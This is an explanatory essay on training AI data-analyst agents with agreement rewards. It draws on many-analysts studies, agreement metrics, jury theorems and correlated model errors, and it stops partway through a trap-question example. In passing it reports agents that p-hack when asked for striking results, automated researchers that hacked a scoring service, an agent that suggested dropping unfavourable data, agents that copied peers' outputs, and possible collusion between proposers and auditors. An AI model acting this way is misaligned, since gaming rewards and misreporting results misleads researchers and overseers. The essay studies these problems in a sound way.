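# Rewarding AI Analysts for Agreement, and the Errors They Share

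## What would it mean to reward AI analysts for agreeing?

An AI analyst is a language-model agent that takes a dataset and a question, writes and runs the analysis code, and reports a numerical estimate and a conclusion. Such agents have become common research tools in about two years. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. Developers also train agents specifically for research. Training requires a reward, which is a number that the training procedure assigns to each attempt so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

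An agreement reward is one way to score AI analysts' conclusions. Several analysts study the same data separately, and the designer rewards each conclusion in proportion to how many of them reach it. The idea comes from many-analysts studies, in which independent human teams test one hypothesis on one dataset and often reach different answers. An agreement reward is appealing because nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand.

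*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) contrasts software, where a test suite can supply the reward, with research, where the intended reward is better science and no program computes that. Developers use proxies instead, such as whether the agent finished the task, the expected files exist and the code passes its unit tests. A study can pass all of these and still be wrong, for instance because correct code computed a metric on the wrong part of the data. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, add that a failed software test rules out a candidate program, whereas another analysis of the same observational data usually produces another plausible explanation.

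### One question, many defensible answers

In a small example, Fa and Culjak asked two agents to use the 2017–2018 wave of NHANES, a US health survey, to test whether people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms. They told one agent to find evidence of this association and the other to find no association, and restricted both to defensible epidemiological choices. The first agent reported that each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported an effect of practically zero (p = 0.855).

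The agents could differ because the question doesn't settle whether to apply the survey weights, whom to exclude, which other variables to adjust for, or how to turn questionnaire answers into a measure of depression. Each of these decisions is a fork, a point where an analyst has two or more defensible options. A specification is a choice of one option at every fork, and it produces one estimate. Four forks with two options each give sixteen specifications. The full set of defensible specifications for a question and dataset is called their multiverse. The verdict is the conclusion the analyst draws, here "supported" or "not supported".

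Agents' verdicts can conflict more than their estimates do. On the first agent's scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045.

Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0 for anything else. If vitamin D had no relation to depression, any single specification would produce a significant result by chance 5% of the time. An agent that ran all sixteen specifications and reported the best one would get a significant result about 56% of the time if the sixteen behaved like independent tests. They overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but real multiverses also contain many more than sixteen specifications. Researchers call reporting the best of many results p-hacking. When an agent does it in training, it is reward hacking,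 which means raising the reward without achieving what the designer wanted the reward to measure.

Research agents have already engaged in reward hacking. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes automated researchers that submitted predictions to a remote scoring service and hacked the score, even though Anthropic had removed the correct labels from their working environment. Capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

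### What agents do when striking results pay

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a test fixed in advance would have done so 5% of the time. But on a well-known minimum-wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification throughout, while on data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it explicitly tried to restrain its search.

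AI analysts show the same tendency in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes experimenters who wanted positive results and an agent that, in some sessions, recommended tricks for getting them, such as dropping the readings from unfavourable days.

In both cases a person asked for something striking. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found the same preference inside the AI systems themselves. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry machine-learning research from plan to finished paper. Each has an internal reward function that picks the most promising of several experiments. That choice should be based on training and validation data, with the test data kept for one final evaluation. Luo and colleagues gave each reward function five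 candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every score. Then they reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A reward function that ignored the test scores would have made the same choice both times.

Both systems changed their choices when the scores were reversed. Across 200 trials in each condition, Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the candidate with the best training and validation scores fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2's fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst-trained candidate in the original condition, but picked it 49% of the time with the scores reversed. Neither system looked at the test data while building its models, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse. The fault lay in selecting which result deserves attention, a step that a training reward would take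 over.

These experiments show that existing agents and selection rules lean towards favourable results. None of the experiments trained an agent to seek significance, but a reward for significance would probably strengthen that tendency.

### From separate runs to a payment

An agreement reward scores an AI analyst's result by whether other analysts would also reach it, instead of by how striking it is. To measure agreement, the designer first assembles a panel of AI analysts. All of them receive the same data and question, but their instructions and underlying models may differ. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) built large populations of analysts this way, by varying the model and the framing of the prompt, and independent runs frequently reached opposite verdicts on each of three datasets.

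If AI analysts are rewarded for agreeing, they have to be isolated from one another. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about stock-market quality, each in its own container with read-only data. In trial runs without that isolation, agents found and copied other agents' outputs. Rewarding agreement would give agents another reason to copy, because copying is the quickest way to agree.

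The next step is to extract a verdict from each analysis. The simplest method, taking the analyst's stated conclusion, is risky. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), an instruction to look for results that fit the hypothesis barely moved the two agents' estimates but flipped one agent's verdict. In 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 in 20, the other agent used a looser rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant. A designer can prevent some of this by setting the rule for turning estimates into verdicts before any run starts.

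What remains is to measure the agreement and to pay somebody for it. Both steps admit more than one version.

### Three ways to measure agreement

In an invented example, ten analysts of the vitamin D question each estimate the change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. Seven reach the verdict "supported" and three reach "not supported".

The simplest measure is the share of the panel with the same verdict. If m analysts, counting the one under evaluation, hold a given verdict in a panel of n, then

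share = m / n

An analyst who says "supported" scores 7/10 = 0.70, and one who says "not supported" scores 3/10 = 0.30.

Leave-one-out agreement removes the analyst's own vote:

leave-one-out = (m − 1) / (n − 1)

The scores become 6/9 = 0.67 and 2/9 = 0.22. The correction matters most for small panels. A lone dissenter among three analysts would score 0.33 under the plain share, which counts its own answer, and 0 under leave-one-out.

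Closeness of estimates ignores verdicts. Let b be the analyst's estimate, M the median estimate of the other analysts, and t a tolerance that the designer sets in advance:

closeness = max(0, 1 − |b − M| / t)

With t = 0.05, an analyst exactly on the median scores 1, and an analyst 0.05 or more away scores 0. In this panel, M is −0.04 no matter which analyst we leave out.

| Analyst | Estimate | Verdict | Share | Leave-one-out | Closeness |
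|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.05 | supported | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 4, 5 | −0.04 | supported | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 6 | −0.06 | supported | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 7 | −0.03 | supported | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −0.03 | not supported | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.00 | not supported | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 10 | +0.01 | not supported | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.0 |

Analysts 7 and 8 have the same estimate, but analyst 8 computed the standard error differently, got a wider interval that includes zero, and therefore reached the other verdict. Verdict agreement rewards analyst 7 three times as much as analyst 8, while closeness rewards them equally. Closeness also has a practical weakness, because it requires every estimate to be on the same scale. An analyst who sorts people into "depressed" and "not depressed" may report an odds ratio, which must be converted before it can go in the table.

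The wording of the verdict can matter as much as the formula. Gao and Xiao also had agents re-examine ten published studies by running every specification that passed a validity check. In one study, 95% of the valid specifications kept the published direction of the effect, but only 3% also kept its statistical significance. Nearly everyone on a panel drawn from those specifications would support the published finding if the designer asked about direction, but reject it if asked about significance.

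A share of 0.70 also does not mean that the claim has a 70% probability of being true. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, points out that the paths through a multiverse are not random samples from a well-defined population, so the frequency of a result across them is not the probability that it is correct. With a panel of AI analysts, the frequency depends partly on which models and prompts the designer chose.

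### Trained panels and frozen panels

In the trained-panel design, the training procedure rewards each analyst for agreeing with the rest of the panel and updates the model accordingly. The standard for each analyst therefore changes as the others learn. If all ten learn to leave out the survey weights, agreement rises whether or not the weights belong in the analysis. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of training without labelled answers, notes that training on a model's own majority vote can bring early gains and then collapse.

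In the frozen-panel design, a separate agent proposes claims, and the designer rewards it when a panel of analysts whose models never change confirms them. The panel cannot drift towards the proposer, but the proposer can learn where the panel is weak. For example, time spent outdoors could both raise vitamin D and improve mood. If panel members routinely forget to adjust for it, claims that rest on this mistake will earn high rewards, and the proposer will have an incentive to produce more of them. It may also learn to offer claims so obvious that no panel would reject them.

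The closest published proposal to a frozen panel is *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which describes a market that would fund independent replication through bounties and escrow. The paper notes that a proposing agent and its auditors could agree to validate an irreproducible experiment and split the payout. Its replicators would repeat experiments, though, which is a stronger check than reanalysing one dataset.

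### The case for paying for agreement

A null result can earn as much as a positive one. If seven of the ten analysts had found no association, "not supported" would have earned 0.67, the same as "supported" does in the table. In the frozen-panel design, this depends on how the designer words the contract. A proposer rewarded for correctly predicting the panel's verdict can earn from either result, but one rewarded only when the panel answers "supported" will never propose a null.

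An analyst also earns little by reporting one lucky specification. Suppose that vitamin D has no effect and that one analyst searches until it finds a significant specification, while the other nine each run a single specification chosen without looking at the results. Each of the nine has a 5% chance of a false positive. Averaged over many datasets, the searcher can expect leave-one-out agreement of about 0.05 if it reports "supported" and 0.95 if it reports "not supported", so it loses nearly all of its reward by reporting what it found. This works only if the other nine don't search too. It also protects against a lucky choice of specification but not against chance patterns in the data, because all ten analysts use the same file.

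The runs are also cheap. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents through three stages each in about 25 hours for 1,558 dollars, or roughly 3.50 dollars per agent per stage. The human study they modelled theirs on took 343 researchers and the equivalent of about 27 years of work. In a trained panel, the measure may cost almost nothing extra, because common training methods already sample several attempts at each question and can compare them.

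Gao and Xiao do not want convergence to be a goal. They argue that many empirical questions have no single best specification, and that if analysts all settled on one, readers would no longer see the disagreement or how much the results depend on the analysts' shared choices. This objection applies more strongly to rewarding agreement than to reporting it, because a report can show the results of the seven analysts who agree alongside those of the three who don't, while a reward would train the three to agree with the seven.

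### What exists and what is only proposed

No published system appears to train data-analysing agents by paying them for agreement with one another. Several come close from different sides.

Robin, a biological discovery system from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses agreement among AI analysts to report results. It can launch ten separate runs of its data-analysis agent, Finch, on the same experimental data and merge the outputs into a consensus (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). No model is trained on the result. In the same work, Finch found that the drug ripasudil raised the activity of interest in retinal cells 7.5-fold, while a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. A measure based only on verdicts would record full agreement despite this difference, because both analyses found an increase.

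Other projects aim to measure the spread of analyses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses many agent runs to find where a reported result falls in the distribution of results that analysts could reasonably have reported. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* announces a benchmark that tests whether agents' analytic choices are consistent, justified and transparent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains an agent on scientific work, but the reward comes from a judge that applies a hidden rubric and can rerun the agent's code.

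The nearest thing to a working agreement reward is *MedZERO* (2026), a system for open-ended medical questions. It has two parts, an Examiner that writes questions with a set of answer options and a Reasoner that answers them with the help of search tools. The Reasoner makes four attempts at each training question without a known correct answer. A separate step matches each free-text answer to one of the options, and the most common option becomes the majority label. The reward for an attempt is then

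reward = majority term + β × grounding term

The majority term is 1 if the attempt matches the majority label and 0 otherwise. The grounding term measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the reasoning, and β sets its weight. If three attempts give one diagnosis and a fourth gives another, the majority term is 1 for the first three and 0 for the fourth.

The Examiner's training resembles the frozen-panel design. The Reasoner stays fixed while the Examiner learns, and part of the Examiner's reward depends on how much the Reasoner's attempts agree with each other. But the reward favors intermediate agreement, since unanimity suggests that a question is too easy. Only questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8 are used to train the Reasoner.

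The results are encouraging in medicine. Average accuracy against reference answers, across six benchmark scores, rose from 12.9% to 35.6% for the smaller of two base models and from 34.9% to 53.6% for the larger. The best competing self-training methods reached 21.2% and 43.7%. It is unclear how much the majority term contributed to these gains, because MedZERO also added search tools, a curriculum and a growing store of medical knowledge. MedZERO includes the grounding term because, according to the paper, self-consistency alone is an unreliable training signal for open-ended answers.

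Data analysis is very different from answering medical examination questions. An examination question usually has an accepted answer somewhere in the literature, so retrieved evidence can correct a mistaken majority. A new question about a new dataset may have no such evidence to retrieve, and the reward would then have to be based on the panel's agreement alone.

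## What have many-analysts studies of human researchers shown?

In many-analysts studies, teams of human researchers analyze the same data to answer the same question, as AI analysts would under an agreement reward, but the teams are not rewarded for agreeing. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) pioneered this kind of study in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, which asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Under the leave-one-out measure, each of the twenty would have received a reward of about 0.68, and each of the nine about 0.29.

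Other fields soon produced similar results. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and their results varied widely. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022), 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams disagreed even about the sign of the effect, as Gao and Xiao note.

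### 164 teams and one futures market

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), which Gao and Xiao imitated with AI agents, measured disagreement more closely than any other many-analysts study. It recruited 164 teams of one or two finance researchers, more than twice as many as any earlier study of this kind. Every team received the same 720 million trade records, covering 17 years of trading in futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies. The teams tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of this market had not changed over time. For each hypothesis, every team chose its own way to measure the feature and estimated its average yearly change in percent.

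A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Menkveld and colleagues use the term nonstandard error for the variation among researchers who analyse the same sample in different ways. They measure it as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In a normal distribution, sampling error alone produces an interquartile range of 1.35 standard errors, so the last column of the table multiplies the teams' median reported standard error by 1.35.

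| Yearly change in | Median estimate (%) | Nonstandard error (points) | Range from sampling error alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Realized bid-ask spread | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Realized bid-ask spread on client orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Market orders as a share of client orders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
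| Clients' gross trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 |

The two kinds of uncertainty are similar in size, but one team's standard error measures only one of them. The middle half of the teams' estimates of the yearly change in market efficiency (roughly, how unpredictable price changes are) ranged from a 6.2% fall to a 0.5% rise.

Teams agreed most on the questions that left them the least to decide. The data mark each trade as a client's or not, so measuring clients' share of volume is close to simple counting, whereas a team has to define market efficiency before measuring it. In the frozen-panel design, a proposer would therefore benefit from asking about things that analysts can count, whether or not those questions are worth asking.

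A few estimates were absurd. One team estimated the yearly change in market efficiency at +74,491%, which raised the mean across teams to +446%, while the median was −1.1%. Any measure of closeness therefore needs to use the median or something equally resistant to outliers.

### A hundred published claims

These studies might exaggerate how much researchers disagree in general, because organisers may have picked datasets that leave unusual room for choice. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many co-authors, 2026) addressed this by taking a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, at least five researchers used the original data to retest one claim that the original authors had backed with a statistical test. 457 reanalysts completed 504 reanalyses. Each reanalyst first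 drew a single conclusion from whatever analyses seemed best, then produced one estimate to compare with the original.

Summaries of this study often mention 34%, or "a third", but two different results in the paper happen to share that figure. Of the 396 comparable effect sizes, 34% fell within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. Separately, for 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst reached the original conclusion.

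| What Aczel and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% of 504 |
| Reanalyses with no effect or an inconclusive result | 24% of 504 |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% of 504 |
| Claims on which all reanalysts agreed with the original | 34 of 100 |
| Claims on which more than 80% did | 39 of 100 |
| Claims on which more than half did | 80 of 100 |
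| Effect sizes within 0.05 of the original | 34% of 396 |
| Effect sizes within 0.20 of the original | 57% of 396 |

The study can sound alarming or reassuring, depending on the row. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes the reanalysts' conclusions as "completely different" from the original ones. That description is hard to reconcile with the 74%, or with the release's remark that most reanalyses confirmed the main claims.

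Unanimous agreement among these researchers helped to identify the sturdier claims. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of confirming the original, all five reanalysts of a claim would have confirmed it about 22% of the time. The actual figure was 34%, so some claims were sturdier than others.

The value of a majority is less clear. On 46 claims, most but not all reanalysts agreed with the original study. Under an agreement reward, the dissenters on those claims would have received less reward, yet Aczel and colleagues found no sign in the peer evaluations that poor statistical practice caused the disagreement. The reanalysts had also read the original paper, which may have anchored them to its methods, although some may have wanted to find something new. A majority verdict can also hide a change in the size of an effect. The average effect was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49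 in the reanalyses. Either the original authors leaned towards large effects, or the reanalysts leaned towards small ones, or both.

### Why the teams disagreed

The human evidence gives only limited support to the idea that weak analysts cause most of the spread in results. If they did, a designer could fix it by hiring better ones. In the red-card study, neither expertise nor prior beliefs about the answer explained the differences between teams. Aczel and colleagues found no relation between self-rated statistical expertise and departures from the original result, but most reanalysts rated themselves highly, so there was little variation to test. Unanimity was somewhat more common among analyses that peers rated medium quality than among those they rated high quality. Aczel and colleagues leave open whether this was noise or whether more sophisticated analysts choose more varied methods.

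In the finance study, Menkveld and colleagues had an outside agency check whether each team's code reproduced its results, and had 34 experienced researchers rate the papers. An increase of one standard deviation in reproducibility was associated with a 25% smaller nonstandard error, and the same increase in the rating with a 33% smaller one. Team quality, judged by publications, seniority, experience and size, made almost no difference to the nonstandard error, although better teams produced fewer extreme estimates. Teams with a publication in a top journal disagreed more than other teams did.

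These findings changed between versions of the study. A working paper, Menkveld, Schertler and Theissen (2021), reported that the spread varied only weakly with team merits, reproducibility or peer rating. For the published version, the project's coordinators switched to statistics that extreme outliers cannot dominate, and the links with reproducibility and rating became clear. The study's conclusion therefore seems to have depended on an analytical choice, which is the kind of effect it was investigating, though the published result is probably the better guide.

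The estimates in the highly rated papers clustered more tightly than the rest, but around the same median. Supporters of agreement rewards could take this as a sign that careful work converges on the centre. It could also mean that the raters preferred conventional methods, which would produce similar estimates, correct or not.

Much of the spread in results came from defensible choices at particular steps of the analysis. In *Multidimensional Signals and Analytic Flexibility* (2023), Coretta and colleagues gave one speech dataset to 46 teams and concluded that researchers might find evidence for or against the same prediction, depending on how they measured the speech signal. Menkveld and colleagues reduced the finance teams' analyses to a handful of decisions and reran the combinations of choices the teams had made. The resulting estimates varied about as widely as the teams' own, although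 they predicted individual teams' results poorly. The statistical model and the sampling frequency mattered most for many questions. On market efficiency, teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find a decline, while some that compared days with weeks or months found an increase.

The method that most analysts choose can also be a risky one. To estimate a trend, 60% of the finance teams averaged relative changes, 35% fitted a trend line, and only 5% used changes in logarithms. A vote among the teams would therefore have selected relative changes. Suppose that a quantity falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100. The relative changes are −50% and +100%, so they average +25%, even though the quantity ended where it started. Changes in logarithms would average zero. Menkveld and colleagues found that averaging relative changes could add especially large noise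 when teams used daily changes to estimate a yearly trend.

Analysts may also disagree because the claim they are testing is vague. Aczel and colleagues think this is a plausible source of the variation, though they could not test it directly. They did find more agreement on experimental studies, where researchers had more control over how the data arose. All reanalysts confirmed the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental studies and fewer than a third of the observational ones. When two teams turn a vague claim into different questions, both can answer their own question correctly. A majority vote then selects the more popular question, even though the losing team has made no mistake that a reward should correct.

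### What happened when the teams saw feedback

The finance teams could revise their estimates in three further stages. In the first, they received comments from two anonymous reviewers. In the second, all teams received the five highest-rated papers, anonymized. In the third, teams no longer had to supply code that produced their results, so a team could adopt the estimate of a paper whose method it admired but could not program.

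By the final stage, the nonstandard error had fallen by 47% and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles by 68%. Only the total fall in the nonstandard error was statistically significant, so Menkveld and colleagues could not confidently attribute it to any one stage. The median estimate barely changed throughout.

A measure of agreement would have shown this as a great improvement, and some of it probably was. Reviewers can catch a wrong unit or a faulty formula, and more than half of the narrowing between the 10th and 90th percentiles seems to have followed their comments. But every team later saw the same five papers. Teams that copied from those papers would have converged whether the papers were right or wrong, and the study's design can't separate copying from correction. The median stayed steady, which could have happened if the central teams were right from the start, but also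 if the outlying teams moved towards a mistake that the central teams shared.

Feedback in a trained panel would resemble these stages, but it would run for many more rounds and would reward the analysts more for moving towards the others.

### Nobody earned more for matching

The human teams had little reason to guess what the others would find. Menkveld and colleagues guaranteed co-authorship to everyone who completed every stage, which they point out removed the need to hunt for significant results. Aczel and colleagues paid most reanalysts a flat 100 dollars per completed reanalysis. To become co-authors, their reanalysts also needed their analysis to pass peer evaluation, but the evaluators judged whether the methods were acceptable and whether the conclusion followed from the results.

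The only cash prize in the finance study rewarded accurate predictions of disagreement. Menkveld and colleagues asked all teams to predict the standard deviation of the estimates, then randomly selected a fifth of the teams for possible payment. A selected team received 300 dollars if one of its predictions, drawn at random, came within 50% of the true figure. On average the predictions were 72% too low. Extreme outliers explain part of this error, but after Menkveld and colleagues trimmed them, most teams' predictions were still too low on five of the six questions. Researchers apparently greatly overestimate how closely their colleagues' analyses resemble their own.

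Organisers also tried hard to keep the analyses independent. Menkveld and colleagues told the teams to work in complete secrecy during the first stage. Aczel and colleagues let reanalysts consult other people, but not anyone who was reanalysing the same dataset. An earlier paper by Aczel and colleagues, *Consensus-Based Guidance for Conducting and Reporting Multi-Analyst Studies* (2021), gives advice on the whole process, from recruiting analysts to reporting the outcomes, and the finance study followed it. In their 2026 study, Aczel and colleagues warn against blanket rules for combining or interpreting results from different analyses, and paying for the majority verdict on every question is one such rule.

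Secrecy cannot make the analysts fully independent, because they all use the same data. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) explains that ordinary meta-analysis overstates precision in this case, because it combines estimates as if each came from a separate sample. The combined standard error therefore shrinks towards zero as more estimates come in. If 100 analysts ran the same regression and each reported a standard error of 2.5, the usual formula would divide by the square root of 100 and give 0.25, even though the analysts had collected no new data.

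To adjust their significance tests, Menkveld and colleagues estimated how many independent tests the 164 finance teams' tests of each hypothesis amounted to. The estimates ranged from 21 for clients' share of volume to 86 for clients' trading revenue. The teams agreed most closely, as measured by nonstandard errors, on the two hypotheses with the fewest independent tests. Counting each team's result as separate evidence would therefore exaggerate the evidence most for those two hypotheses.

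### Was the majority right?

In the finance study, nobody can check whether the teams' answers are correct. Menkveld and colleagues describe the variation between teams as erratic rather than erroneous, because they see no single right path through the analysis. O'Donovan (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, a set of slides discussing an AI rerun of the study, concludes that when the human results are used as a benchmark, a match is evidence of alignment with research practice, not of accuracy. The reanalyses of published claims have the same limitation. When four out of five researchers confirm a claim on the original data, they show that it holds up under other analyses of those data, but a biased sample would mislead all five.

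Organisers can build a many-analysts study around a known answer. In *Assessing Theoretical Conclusions with Blinded Inference to Investigate a Potential Inference Crisis* (2019), Starns and colleagues asked researchers to interpret psychological data without telling them which experimental conditions had produced the data. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Salganik and colleagues scored teams' predictions about people's lives against outcomes the teams had not seen. With either design, an organiser can grade the majority's answer as well as each team's. Prediction contests are less informative about research conclusions, though, because a team can predict an outcome well without knowing what causes it.

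O'Donovan proposes something similar for the finance questions. Researchers would first settle on a ground truth, then vary the prompts, critic agents and feedback loops to see which bring AI analysts closer to it.

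## How much does agreement prove when analysts share errors?

Rewarding analysts for agreement relies on the old idea that when several people reach the same answer separately, the answer is probably right. The mathematical form of this idea shows how strong agreement can be as evidence and what weakens it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. He also assumed that they are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more likely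 to be right (leaving aside ties), and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

If AI analysts made errors independently and each reached the correct verdict on 74% of questions, a majority of three would be right 83% of the time, a majority of nine 94%, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99%. When all nine agreed, they would be wrong about once in 12,000 times. Rewarding agreement would then work almost as well as rewarding correct answers.

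Independence is a demanding condition, though. Keeping analysts in separate containers, as Gao and Xiao did, stops them from influencing one another, but according to the encyclopedia it does not guarantee that their votes are statistically independent. Anything that influences several voters at once is a common cause, and it makes their votes correlated even if they never communicate. For example, if a lying witness has fooled one juror, he has probably fooled others too.

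### Where shared errors come from

AI analysts have more common causes of error than human analysts do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists such causes for AI agents doing AI safety research, but the list applies to other subjects too. Different pieces of research often share assumptions and methods, and human researchers share biases. AI agents also share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), training processes and training data. The table shows how common causes could mislead a whole panel on the vitamin D question.

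| Common cause | Possible effect on the vitamin D panel | Do human panels share it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same sample | By chance, people with little vitamin D in this survey had unusually many depressive symptoms | Yes |
| A confounder | Time outdoors raises vitamin D and improves mood, and nobody adjusts for it | Yes |
| Measurement error | The questionnaire counts tiredness from physical illness as depression, and ill people have less vitamin D | Yes |
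| Model weights | Copies of one model all drop people with incomplete answers | No |
| Training data | Different models learned from the same example code, which ignores the survey weights | Partly, through textbooks and courses |
| Prompts | The instructions steer every analyst towards one measure of depression | Partly, through the organisers' instructions |
| Tools | A data-loading tool reads the code for "refused to answer" as a high depression score | Partly, through common software |

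A designer can vary the models, prompts and tools, but even very different analysts still share the chance patterns and flaws in their data.

One shared fault can defeat a vote. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a panel of three AI reviewers in which any two can decide the outcome. Without a shared fault, the panel failed in at most 1.3% of cases. With one, the failure rate ranged from 82%, when the fault was in a computation, to 99.6%, when it was in what the reviewers observed. These faults were severe and misled each reviewer at least 70% of the time. The simulation doesn't show how often such faults occur.

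### Counting effective votes

A designer can measure how much analysts' errors overlap by giving them questions with known answers and recording a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between two analysts' records is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. The average correlation over all pairs is written ρ (rho).

Suppose that n analysts' errors each have variance v. The variance of their average error is then

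v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent analysts it would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent analysts that would carry as much information as the panel does:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the term 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. With ρ = 0.3, a panel of 100 analysts counts as 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3 effective votes. No panel can have more than 1/ρ effective votes, which here is 3.33. The first ten analysts provide 2.7, and the next ninety together add less than 0.6.

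The formula is hard to apply to agreement rewards because calculating ρ requires known answers. A designer who lacks them has to estimate ρ on other questions that do have known answers and hope that the estimate also holds for the original ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have more capable successors. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 votes. On two similar datasets they counted as 2.35 and 2.48.

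The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. (One method that used the correlations themselves did better on one dataset, but worse than a simple majority on another.)

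All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors had been independent. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these pairs and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. As a result, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

When human annotators are divided, some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that happen to be in the minority. But this cannot explain most of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes. They counted as 1.99 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, where the correct choice did not depend on the annotators. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the output made almost no difference.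 Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the count to 1.94.

Classifying a pair of sentences is much simpler than analysing a dataset. AI analysts could make different choices at many points in an analysis, so the figure of two votes may not apply to them. But there is little reason to expect newer models to solve the problem by themselves. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found even higher correlations among three frontier models of 2026.

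Hossain and colleagues also show how overlapping errors can distort a statistical test. They ran five smaller models with two prompt styles each, making ten judges whose votes counted as about 3.5 independent votes. Each judge compared the preferred and rejected responses in 100 pairs, for a total of 1,000 votes. Treating each vote as a separate observation gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, well below it. When they repeated this with many samples of 100 pairs, the test on individual votes was significant and the test on pairs was not in 28% of samples.

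The effective number of votes measures how much information a panel has lost. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often the majority will be right. In their data, three frontier models counted as 1.4 votes, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven counted as 3.8 votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time.

### Trap questions

Errors can also cluster on particular questions. In an invented example, 80% of questions are ordinary, and each analyst gets an ordinary question right with probability 0.9. The other 20% are trap questions, on which the obvious analysis gives the wrong answer, perhaps because it omits an important confounder. Each analyst gets a trap question right with probability 0.1. Within each type of question, the analysts' errors are independent.

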